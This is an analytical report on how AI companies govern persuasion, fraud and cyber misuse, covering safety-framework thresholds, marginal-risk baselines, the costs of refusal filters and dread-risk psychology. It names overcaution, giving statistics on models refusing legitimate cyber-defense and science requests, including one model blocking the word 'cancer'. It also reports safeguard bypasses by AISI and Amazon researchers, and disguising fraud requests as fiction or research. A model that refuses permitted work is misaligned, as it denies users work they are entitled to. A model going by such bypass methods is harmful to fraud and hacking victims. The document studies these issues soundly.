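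CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of American campaigns used AI chatbots to start text conversations with voters before the November elections. These chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, and some try to change voters' minds.

| Method | People reached | Shift | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert arguments in a widely used chatbot | 100 million | 1 point | 1 million |
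| One campaign texting 5,000 voters a day for 60 days | 300,000 | 21 points | 63,000 |

The less effective method changes about 16 times as many answers because it reaches many more people. Both figures could be far too high, since the covert effect may be zero and most voters who get a campaign text won't stay for a long conversation. If the second effect faded as fast as it did in the British experiments, only about 9,000 of the 63,000 changes would last ten months. Few people could attempt the first method, since it requires control of a popular chatbot, but a usage policy is weak protection against it if the company that writes the policy is also doing the persuading.

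Changing someone's answer isn't necessarily harmful, either. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Only manipulation is clearly harmful, and there is no agreed value for h, the harm done by each success.

On politics, these results mostly support OpenAI's decision. OpenAI's criteria require a measurement that closely tracks the potential for harm. Researchers can measure a model's persuasive ability quite precisely, but the difference between 21 points and 1 suggests that this measurement doesn't meet that requirement. The harm also looks partly reversible, because opinions drift back and Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could undo the effect of a conspiracy argument. Elections are an exception because voters can't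 change their votes afterward.

The results are less reassuring about scams. A scammer needs only one payment, not a lasting change of mind. In the charity experiment, people had given their money by the end of a chat that typically took ten minutes, and they didn't get it back when the effect later faded. Scammers also concentrate on people who are willing to keep talking, so the experiments with willing participants are more relevant to scams than to politics. However, giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from handing over one's savings.

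### How thresholds and usage policies differ

| | Framework thresholds | Usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Mainly before release | Mainly after release |
| What triggers action | A finding that a model has a dangerous ability | Signs that a customer has broken a rule |
| Whether it can stop a release | Yes, until safeguards are adequate | No, but the company can block requests and close accounts |
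| What OpenAI publishes | Test results and the reasons for major release decisions | Threat reports on operations it has disrupted |
| Who can enforce it | The company's leaders and board, and California for the commitments it covers | The company, against its customers |

The two systems overlap. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said that the teams that write its usage policies also monitor models in use, act against violations and pass what they learn to the safety teams upstream. Google's framework also lets the company revise a safety case after release if monitoring turns up new evidence. But in a framework, monitoring is one of the safeguards a company may need before it can release a model that has crossed a threshold, and OpenAI no longer has a threshold for persuasion.

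The companies also publish much less about enforcement than about tests. OpenAI's framework commits the company to releasing its test results for each tracked category with every major deployment. For persuasion, the framework links to a February 2025 threat report but promises no regular count of banned accounts or of cases referred to the authorities. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 15 pages on assessing harmful manipulation, more than on weapons or hacking, and less than one page on monitoring and account enforcement after launch.

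Counts of bans would help but would be hard to interpret. One person may open ten accounts, and a ban doesn't show how many people the account deceived before the company closed it. A rise in bans could mean more misuse or better detection. A company that cut its investigations team might report an improvement because it would find fewer violations.

Outsiders have little power over how well a company enforces its own usage policy. SB 53's penalties don't cover promises that appear only in a usage policy. General laws still apply, including the consumer protection laws that Virginia and Oregon are using in their cases over Grok, but those cases began almost a year after the surge of images.

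### Whether enforcement is enough

A good reason to leave persuasion to a trust-and-safety team is that it can respond quickly. If scammers switch from fake romances to fake job offers, investigators can start looking for the new scam the same week. Safety frameworks change more slowly. Rijo counts four editions of Google's in 23 months, which is fast for a corporate policy but still leaves about eight months between versions. Investigators also see real conversations, so they can tell how many people an operation contacts and whether those people reply.

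Enforcement can also distinguish between users, whereas withholding a model stops every use of it. The ability that raised money for Save the Children would also help a fake charity, and the models that promoted conspiracy theories also talked people out of them. Closing the fake charity's account would stop its fraud while leaving the legitimate uses available. Because persuasion has so many legitimate uses, this is probably the best argument for OpenAI's approach.

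The main weakness of OpenAI's approach is that no published level of total harm obliges the company to do more. If investigators shut down 100 scam operations one year and 1,000 the next, OpenAI could present each closure as a success. However many scams there were, its framework would not require it to decide whether the model should stay available on the same terms, whereas a single test result can force that decision for biological weapons.

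Enforcement also works best against operations that look suspicious. Workers in scam compounds asked ChatGPT to translate or polish friendly messages, and a company that blocked all such requests would lose many legitimate users.

OpenAI could keep its present division of work and still set a limit on total misuse. For example, it could estimate and publish how many people banned accounts had contacted before it caught them, and commit to restricting a feature or referring the matter to its board if that number passed a certain level in a quarter. The count from its logs would be partial, because customers can copy a message and send it elsewhere, and the company can't count operations it never finds. But the limit would depend on how much people were using the model to deceive others, which the 2023 thresholds never measured.

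## The argument that other models already offer the same help

If a company restricts its model because too many customers use it to deceive people, those customers might move to a rival's model. This is a serious objection to any threshold for frequent, low-severity misuse. If a scammer can switch to a free model that writes nearly as well, restricting the first model prevents little harm and deprives its honest users of something useful.

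The amount of harm a refusal prevents depends on two quantities:

Share of harm prevented = 1 − (share of misusers who switch × effectiveness of the other model, relative to the first)

If 90% of scammers switch to another model that is 95% as effective, the refusal prevents 14.5% of the harm. If only 30% switch, it prevents 71.5%.

A refusal could make matters worse if it leads a scammer to switch from the company's service, where investigators can close the account, to an open-weight model on a private computer, where they cannot see what the scammer is doing.

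A model's marginal risk is the danger it adds beyond what people could already do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a method for judging open-weight models. They recommended first establishing how much harm people could do with closed models and ordinary tools such as search engines, and how well existing defenses cope, then assessing what an open model adds. Companies now also compare their own closed models with whatever else is available.

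### What the companies' clauses allow

OpenAI's framework lets it lower its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk for everyone and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. To make the change, OpenAI must judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it in April 2025, Fortune reported.

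The last of these conditions is weaker than it looks. If a rival blocks 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 95%, OpenAI could drop to 51% and still be more protective than the rival. If the rival's model is open-weight, users can remove its refusals, so almost any safeguard would satisfy the condition. Protection therefore comes mainly from the condition on overall risk, which depends on what OpenAI considers a meaningful increase.

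Even without this clause, rivals' models can affect a decision. When OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the risk that other companies' models already create. The clause may not last, since OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

Google's framework has a similar provision. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, the company considers what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. Google may also accept weaker security against theft than it recommends if it matches what others apply to similar models. An earlier version of the framework was stricter in that, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Google could adjust its security on these grounds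 only if the other models had not "demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks".

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. It also committed to follow the stricter measures where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Rivals' behavior can therefore raise Anthropic's safeguards above its own plan, whereas under OpenAI's clause it can only lower OpenAI's safeguards. But Anthropic no longer promises to reduce its models' risk to an acceptable level on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

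*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about this than to keep promises the company won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

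Some companies compare their models with existing tools earlier, when they decide whether a model is dangerous at all. The descriptions of Meta, Amazon and Microsoft in this table come from the Forum's June 2025 survey. Google's cyber threshold is the September 2025 version, as classified by Anterola and colleagues.

| Company and decision | What it compares the model with | Does the baseline move? |
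|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, threshold for known biological and chemical weapons | Tools available in 2021 | No |
| OpenAI, choice of safeguards | Rivals' models and their safeguards | Yes |
| Google, cyber threshold | A world without generative AI | No |
| Google, decision to release | Other publicly available models | Yes |
| Anthropic, threshold for new weapons | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | No |
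| Meta, "net new" outcomes | Existing tools, including other frontier models | Yes |
| Amazon, "uplift" | Existing tools and other public research | Yes |
| Microsoft, "marginal capability uplift" | Current tools, including open-weight models | Yes |

OpenAI and Meta both use the phrase "net new", but they define it differently. OpenAI asks whether people could achieve the outcome without frontier AI, so it doesn't count a rival's model as an existing tool, while Meta does. If ten companies already offered models that could run a romance scam from start to finish, an eleventh model with the same ability could still enable a net new outcome by OpenAI's definition, but not by Meta's.

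None of these provisions currently covers ordinary scams, because the frameworks don't. But if a company added a fraud threshold, provisions like these would probably determine whether it ever led to action.

### How far behind the free models are

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Even a short lag can help defenders against hacking. If an open-weight model took six months to match a closed model's hacking ability, for example, safeguards on the closed model would have given defenders that time to find and fix flaws before anyone could download a model with the same ability.

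Scams don't require a frontier model, so the capability gap between models hardly matters for them. In the AI Security Institute's tests of 14 models on fraud, Mai and colleagues found no clear tendency for larger or newer models to help more. The most usable answers for a criminal came from an "uncensored" version of Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 Meta model small enough to run on a good laptop. When the criminal purpose was disguised, it averaged 3.26 on the six-point scale, compared with 1.45 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference is due more to how readily the models refuse than to how capable they are. The uncensored models no longer tended to refuse, but they retained some of their training. For example, one gave advice on inventing backstories for dating profiles, then reminded the user to be honest and not to create a fake persona.

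When a model refuses a scammer, the easiest alternative may be to try the same model again with a better cover story. Mai and colleagues found that presenting the same requests as research or fiction raised the average score by 0.86 points, though most answers still gave little practical help.

For scam messages, then, the second quantity in the formula is probably close to 1. That leaves the share of people who would switch.

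### Which models criminals choose

There is very little systematic evidence about which AI models criminals use. Mai and colleagues note that incident reports rarely specify the model. Companies publish reports on misuse of their own products, so OpenAI's reports describe criminals who use ChatGPT. Nobody can publish such a report about people who run Llama at home, so their absence from the record doesn't indicate how many there are.

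The interviews with people from scam compounds are more useful because the researchers asked the workers themselves. The workers had used ChatGPT even though free open-weight models were available by then. Convenience seems the most likely reason, since ChatGPT needs no setup and translates well. Their requests also looked harmless, so ChatGPT was unlikely to refuse them. The interviews are therefore limited evidence about whether the workers would have switched models if refused, because people whose requests succeed have no reason to look elsewhere.

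An open-weight model avoids the access fees that deter scam compounds from full automation, but someone has to rent or buy hardware and keep it running. The phishing experiment at the German university got the cost below three cents an email with open-weight models, so the expense is no great obstacle for an operation with hundreds of staff. The setup cost is the same for ten victims as for ten thousand, so large gangs are the most likely to switch and casual offenders the least likely.

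The best evidence that many people don't switch to another tool comes from Grok. Tools for making fake nudes had existed for years before the surge on X, yet Grok's daily output was more than a hundred times that of a busy 4chan board for such requests. If the older tools had been good substitutes in practice, most of those users would already have been using them. When X limited the feature to paying users, the number of images fell sharply. Some of the demand may have moved to Grok's own app or to other sites where nobody was counting, but most of it probably didn't, because many users had joined in because it was easy and others were doing it.

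The argument is strong for organized fraud and weak for misuse that depends on impulse or convenience. Even if other models can give the same help, the harm depends on how many people would go to the trouble of using them, and tests of peak capability don't measure that.

### Risk creep

The argument can hold for each model individually but fail for a series of models. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for increases in risk that are each too small to count as "net new" but compound across the series.

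Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each raises cybercrime by 2% over the level after the previous release. Cybercrime starts at $500 billion a year, GovAI's central estimate, and each developer would act if its own model added $100 billion.

| Model | Added by this model | Added since the start | Yearly cybercrime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $510.0 billion |
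| 5th | $10.8 billion | $52.0 billion | $552.0 billion |
| 9th | $11.7 billion | $97.5 billion | $597.5 billion |
| 10th | $12.0 billion | $109.5 billion | $609.5 billion |

No model adds much more than a tenth of the threshold, so every developer can truthfully report that its release made little difference, even though the models together add about $110 billion in harm a year.

The example assumes that each model adds something. If the models were perfect substitutes, the first would add $10 billion and the other nine would add nothing. In practice, a new model is likely to be a little cheaper, more fluent or more widely available than the last, so it is more likely to add a little than nothing.

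An addition of 2% is also nearly impossible to detect. If a model raised a scam's success rate from 10% to 10.2%, an uplift trial would need more than 350,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The largest phishing experiment described earlier had 7,741 people in all. A developer that tested its model honestly would find no significant effect and could easily conclude that the release didn't "meaningfully increase" the risk, and ten developers in turn could each reach the same conclusion.

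Safeguards can gradually weaken in the same way. Once one company has relaxed its rules until they are only slightly stricter than the weakest developer's, the next company has a reason to relax its own. The Forum warns that an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model without considering these effects.

### Fixed and moving baselines

A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, would capture the gradual increase in harm in the example. Measured against that baseline, total harm passes $100 billion when the tenth model comes out. But the tenth developer would then be held responsible for $109.5 billion of harm, even though withholding its model would prevent only $12 billion because the first nine models would stay on the market.

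The estimate that a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cybercrime depends heavily on the baseline. Anterola and colleagues use a fixed one, a world without AI. By their method, a model that performs like GPT-5.5 on the simulated attack would add $55.9 billion, and one that never completes the attack would add $49.9 billion. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both public, no other model existed, and criminals switched freely to the better one, Mythos Preview would add $12 billion a year beyond what GPT-5.5 would add alone.

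| Who withholds a model | Added harm that remains | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $67.9 billion | None |
| OpenAI alone | $67.9 billion | None |
| Anthropic alone | $55.9 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Both | None | $67.9 billion |
| Both, but weaker free models exist | $49.9 billion | $18.0 billion |

With a moving baseline, OpenAI's model adds no harm and Anthropic's adds $12 billion, all from attacks on large firms. Low-skill crimes such as phishing make up most of the full estimate, but they count toward neither company's total because each can say the other's model offers the same help. A moving baseline therefore tends to exclude the frequent, low-severity harm that many models can assist with and keep the harm that only the most capable model makes possible.

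The last row is the best case for a moving baseline. Once people have downloaded a model that writes good phishing emails, no company can take it back, and two restrained developers could prevent only $18 billion between them. A fixed baseline would still attribute the full $67.9 billion to them and might lead them to refuse many legitimate requests for little benefit. The fourth row is different because the alternative is a rival's online service. The rival can tighten its safeguards tomorrow, or a regulator can require both companies to act at once, so it is wrong to treat the rival's present behavior as fixed.

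A fixed baseline can also go out of date for reasons unrelated to AI. If banks became much better at stopping stolen payments, a comparison with 2021 would mix their progress with the model's effects. Testing against a fixed baseline is getting harder too, because researchers can tell a control group not to use a chatbot but can't give it the internet of 2021, before AI-written pages and summaries filled the search results. Even so, a company needs a fixed baseline to measure how much has changed since AI arrived.

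A single developer can use a moving baseline to see how much its next release will change, provided that it counts the people who wouldn't bother to use an alternative, while governments or the industry as a whole can use a fixed one to see when the combined effect has become too large. The Forum suggests that each developer commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information about its safeguards for others to do the same. That would discourage developers from being the first to relax their safeguards, but it wouldn't stop harm from growing while everyone's safeguards stayed the same.

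Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold so that no company gains by adopting a weaker one, but they acknowledge that nobody can enforce it yet. California, for example, can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework but not for falling short of a shared standard. The cyber threshold they propose would also leave out scams. Covering scams would require someone to add up the small contributions of many models since a set date and apply new duties to all of their developers once the total passed a limit.

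## What restricting writing and coding help would cost

New duties to prevent fraud would probably lead developers to refuse more requests, many of them from honest people. The closest precedent is in computer security, where OpenAI and Anthropic limited what their models would do during 2026 for people looking for flaws in software. Attackers and defenders look for these flaws in much the same way. Persuasive writing is similarly ambiguous, since a charity and a swindler may ask for nearly identical text.

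### Who lost access to cyber help

Fortune (2026) reported that in February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to paying ChatGPT users for everyday coding but kept high-risk security work for vetted professionals. OpenAI also delayed full access through its API, which lets other software send requests to the model, because customers could have used the API to automate the model at scale.

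In April OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High for cyber ability, the level that requires safeguards before release. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests and added a classifier, a small model that sorts text, to pick out conversations about cybersecurity. A second model checks those conversations and blocks high-risk answers. People outside the company's Trusted Access for Cyber program can't use GPT-5.5 for large automated searches for vulnerabilities, although OpenAI accepts that such searches would help defenders.

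OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request for code that exploits a published flaw, to check that a fix works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks which version of the software is installed, but a verified defender gets the code. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, will test the code on a live system.

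Before the release, experts at the AI Security Institute spent six hours developing a way around these safeguards that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

Anthropic was stricter with Fable 5, which it released in June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the model's classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" much larger than in any earlier launch. Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model because Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. The model returned with a new classifier that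 blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more routine coding.

### What defenders reported

The best measurement of mistaken refusals comes from older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague or watered-down answers as refusals. Anthropic's model refused 19.5%, OpenAI's 10.2% and Meta's 6.6%.

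The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware, but none about reading logs. They refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they had permission, compared with 11.6% from other students. When the researchers removed those statements and tried again, the 21.8% rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers often make the same claim, so the models may have learned to associate it with misuse.

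For the 2026 models, most of the evidence is complaints. A security researcher at IBM told Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, that the model refused even to read a blog post. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, counts dozens of reported mistakes in OpenAI's programming tool, which sends flagged requests to a weaker model. The security company Luta Security complained that Anthropic's changes would make defenders slower than attackers. Like the open-source maintainers' complaints about AI-written code, these complaints don't show how often the problems they describe occur.

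The companies' own figures don't show how many harmless users are affected either. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, but that would include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. OpenAI says the safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, its June model, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones and can hinder harmless users, but it doesn't say how many. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, though its safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

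### How verification works

Since a model can't check a claim someone types into a chat, both companies verify people separately. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations | Two days |
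| Red Team | Authorized attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organizations, up to 75 users each | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, up to 25 users each | None |

Individuals need a paid account and a government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number, and those applying for the Red Team tier must also confirm that they run background checks. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government. Anthropic warns that people in every tier may still get mistaken refusals.

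Verification can take only a few days, as Helton describes in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. But some legitimate defenders may not qualify. In October, Anthropic said it considers the legal environment an organization works in and is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

Approval for a lower level of access may also change little. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users approved for the first level, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires the second level, completed 95.0%. OpenAI chose unusually sensitive requests and intends the first level for other work, such as reviewing code, so these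 figures don't measure how often the models refuse by mistake.

### Why rare fraud makes a good filter look bad

None of these cyber restrictions covers ordinary scams. Anthropic lists fraud as outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers unless it involves malware or another form of hacking, though separate classifiers block some of the topics it lists as out of scope. Restricting persuasive writing help in the same way would be harder because many more people need that help for honest reasons.

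Suppose people send a million requests for persuasive messages, and a filter catches 95% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. The number of legitimate requests it blocks for each fraudulent one it catches depends on how common fraud is.

| Share of requests that are fraudulent | Fraudulent requests blocked | Honest requests blocked | Honest requests blocked for each fraudulent one |
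|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 19,980 | 21 |
| 1% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 95,000 | 18,000 | 0.2 |

In the first row, fewer than 5% of the blocked requests are fraudulent, although the filter classifies 98% of all requests correctly. Nobody outside the companies knows which row is closest to the truth.

Whether 21 mistakes are too many depends on how much harm each refusal prevents and how much of honest users' time it wastes. In the hypothetical scam at the start of this report, an average attempt did $100 of harm. Blocking 950 attempts would prevent $95,000 of losses, or $4.75 for each honest request blocked. If most of the scammers switched to another model and only 14.5% of the harm disappeared, the benefit would fall to 69 cents per honest request blocked. At $17 an hour, that is about two and a half minutes of someone's time, and rewriting a refused request could easily take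 longer.

The calculation assumes that each fraudulent request produces one message to one victim. If the scammer sends that message to 100 people, the benefit rises to $69 per honest request blocked, and the filter looks worthwhile. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers weigh a request's risks, its value to defenders, and how often legitimate users make it. For fraud, they would also need to know how many people each answer reaches.

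### Why the same errors are easier to accept for pathogens

Suppose instead that people send 20,000 requests for help with a dangerous pathogen, and again 0.1% are malicious. The same filter would block 19 malicious requests and about 400 honest ones. The ratio is still 21 to 1, but 400 researchers are few enough for a company to verify individually.

A missed request could also do far more harm. On Righetti's central figures, an attempt with a working virus would kill 500,000 people on average, a loss of about $4.4 trillion at the value the US government assigns to each death. If blocking one malicious request lowered the chance of such an attempt by one in a million, the block would be worth $4.4 million, or roughly $200,000 for each honest researcher it inconvenienced. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it accepted a high rate of false alarms in biology because misuse there could be catastrophic.

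But a filter blocks few honest requests only if it is narrow. The Executive Brief quotes an immunologist who complained that Fable 5 treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on a standard test of graduate-level science fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted refusals as wrong answers, which implies that the safeguards blocked about 40% of the questions. A filter this broad affects students and doctors as well as the few people who work with dangerous pathogens.

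### The benefits at stake

Writing is one of the main things people use chatbots for. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) classified about a quarter of messages in mid-2025 as requests for writing help and about 4% as programming. The coding share is low partly because the study covered only personal accounts and left out the API. About two-thirds of the writing requests were to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user supplied, and workers in scam compounds make similar requests.

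Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week at that time, and a quarter of those is 4.5 billion. A filter that wrongly blocked 2% of that quarter would refuse 90 million requests a week. The real number would be lower because many writing requests aren't persuasive and wouldn't look suspicious, but even a tenth of 90 million is 9 million.

Chatbots also help people avoid fraud. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them. The estimate counts uses rather than money, and OpenAI has an interest in the result. When someone pastes in a scam message to ask whether it is genuine, the request contains the text of the scam. A crude filter might block it, just as the older models refused students who were analyzing malware.

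Restricting coding help would also hinder people who find and fix software flaws. AI scanners led to hundreds of bug fixes in curl, and OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Google has since fixed both. If access required verification, small organizations may struggle most with the process. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for those who protect essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

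### Acting on accounts instead of single requests

A company can also act on patterns in an account's requests rather than on single requests. Suppose the million requests in the example come from 50,000 accounts that send 20 each, and scammers own 50 of the accounts. The company acts only when the filter flags at least five of an account's 20 requests.

| Method | Fraud stopped | Honest use blocked |
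|---|---|---|
| Block each flagged request | 950 of 1,000 requests | 19,980 requests |
| Act on accounts, if mistakes are random | All 50 accounts | About 2 accounts |
| Act on accounts, if mistakes always affect the same people | All 50 accounts | 999 accounts |

If the filter's mistakes are random, an honest person will almost never be wrongly flagged five times, and the problem nearly disappears. But some honest people, such as fundraisers and debt collectors, regularly write messages that look suspicious. If all the mistakes fall on 2% of honest users, the filter again catches about 20 honest users for every scammer. The real distribution is probably in between. Campbell and colleagues found that refusals were concentrated in certain tasks, which suggests that some people would be flagged far more often than others.

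A scammer could also send several messages before the company noticed. That delay is tolerable when each instance does little harm, but it wouldn't be for questions about a pathogen, where even one answer might do too much harm.

OpenAI already works partly this way, and calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool". Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a business that builds on its models can lose access for up to seven days if its traffic looks suspicious, unless it appeals successfully. One customer's misuse can therefore cut off all the others. If the business gives each customer a separate identifier, however, OpenAI can suspend only the customer responsible, after warnings and a human review.

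Looking for patterns requires a company to keep records of what people write, and sometimes to have staff read them. Those records could leak or reach the police. When OpenAI has agreed not to retain a customer's data, it also blocks individual suspicious requests, so people who want more privacy may have to accept more refusals.

### Identity checks and rate limits

Account-level measures work poorly if a banned scammer can open another account the next day. Identity checks make that harder. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting would stop nearly all low-skill cybercrime, but checking that someone is a real person is much weaker than checking that they have a good reason to use the model. A scam compound with 300 workers could have each of them pass a face check, and other gangs could pay people to use their accounts, as they already pay money mules. Identity checks would also shut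 out people without a passport or driver's license, and people asking about something private might not want their name attached to it.

A rate limit directly reduces N, the number of attempts. OpenAI's delay in opening the API was a strong rate limit because it held back automation without refusing any particular request. To limit scams, a company might let each account write 200 persuasive messages a week, far more than most people need.

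On its own, this limit would do little to stop the gang in the labor-cost example, which spends $10,000 a week at $0.10 per attempt. If accounts cost $20 a month, the limit would add about 2.3 cents to each attempt, and the gang could still afford about 81,000 attempts a week, down from 100,000. Allowing only one account per verified person would hurt the gang much more, because it would need about 500 people to make 100,000 attempts. Charities and small businesses that write to thousands of supporters or customers would also reach the limit, so the company would need a way to approve them for more. Neither the limit nor the one-account rule would help much against bulk phishing, where the gang needs the model to write only one message.

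## Road deaths after September 11 and the fear of rare disasters

AI companies accept many mistaken refusals to prevent a biological catastrophe, but have no comparable limit on frequent small harms. Fear is one possible explanation, since people sometimes avoid a rare disaster by taking a greater but more ordinary risk. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,600 more people died on the roads over the next year as a result.

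### The estimate of extra road deaths

Gigerenzer studied dread risks, which are unlikely events that kill many people at once. He suggested that fear of another hijacking made people drive instead of fly, although driving is more dangerous. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (Gigerenzer, 2004) found that the extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001 outnumbered the 256 passengers who died on the four planes. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) extended the analysis to 18 months.

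Nobody recorded how many people drove instead of flying, so he relied on national totals. Air travel in October 2001 was 20% lower than a year earlier, and in December it was still 12% lower. Road travel grew faster than it had before the attacks, especially on the rural interstates that people use for long trips.

| Period | Growth in miles driven, all roads | Growth, rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
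| January–August 2001 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| October–December 2001 | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| January–March 2002 | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | 0.5% | −0.2% |

(Growth is relative to the same months a year earlier.)

To estimate the deaths, Gigerenzer took the average number of fatal crashes in the same months of 1996 to 2000 and added nine a month, because crashes in 2001 had exceeded the average by that much before the attacks. From October 2001 to September 2002, fatal crashes exceeded this baseline by 1,505. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that makes 1,595 deaths, six times the number of passengers on the planes and about half the roughly 3,000 people the attacks killed.

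### Challenges to the estimate

Su and colleagues (2009) disputed that driving increased unusually after the attacks. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) summarizes the dispute. American driving grew by an average of 2.91% a year from 1970 to 2004, so the 2.9% growth after the attacks was normal, and the slow growth earlier in 2001 was unusual. Su and colleagues found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, where drug and alcohol citations for drivers also rose. They concluded that stress had made people drive worse.

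Gigerenzer and a co-author replied in 2012 with figures for each state. Monthly driving had risen by 27.2 miles per person, compared with an average of 9.9 miles in the previous five years. It rose most in states with many highways or cars per person, and deaths rose where driving did, whether or not the state was near New York. This pattern fits a switch from planes to cars better than stress. But the table implies that driving was only about 2% above its earlier trend, while fatal crashes were about 4% above the baseline. Extra driving at the usual crash rate would therefore explain roughly half of the extra deaths.

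In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, Oliver Kuss asks whether Gigerenzer drew a conclusion about individuals from data on whole populations. National totals can't show whether the people who died had given up a flight. Some travelers may also have avoided airports because of the new security checks rather than out of fear. Some people probably switched from flying to driving and died as a result, but the estimate of 1,595 deaths is uncertain.

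In March 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (2005), a study by López-Rousseau, found that Spaniards then avoided trains, as Americans had avoided planes after September 11, but only for about two months and without driving more. Road traffic and fatal crashes both fell. Spain had fewer cars per person than the United States and good public transport, and decades of terrorism may have made a single attack less shocking.

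Ayton and colleagues found a different pattern in London after the bombings of July 2005. Over the following months, people made 7.1% fewer underground journeys than expected and 10.6% more bicycle journeys. In the second half of the year, 214 more cyclists than expected were injured or killed, a rise of 15.4%, but car casualties didn't increase. So whether the fear of a disaster causes more deaths depends on what people do instead and how dangerous that is.

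### Dread, unknown risks and psychic numbing

*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) explains why some hazards frighten people more than their death tolls would suggest. Psychologists asked people to rate hazards on many qualities, and the ratings mostly fell along two dimensions. A hazard ranks high on "dread" if it seems uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic, or if its risks and benefits fall on different people. It ranks high on "unknown" if it is new, hard to observe or slow to show its effects. The more people dread a hazard, the more strictly they want the government to regulate it. Experts' judgments of risk follow expected yearly deaths more closely than the public's do.

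An epidemic created with AI would rank high on both dimensions. Fraud is old and familiar, and usually not fatal. Fake sexual images fall in between, because the technology is new and the victim has little control over where the images spread.

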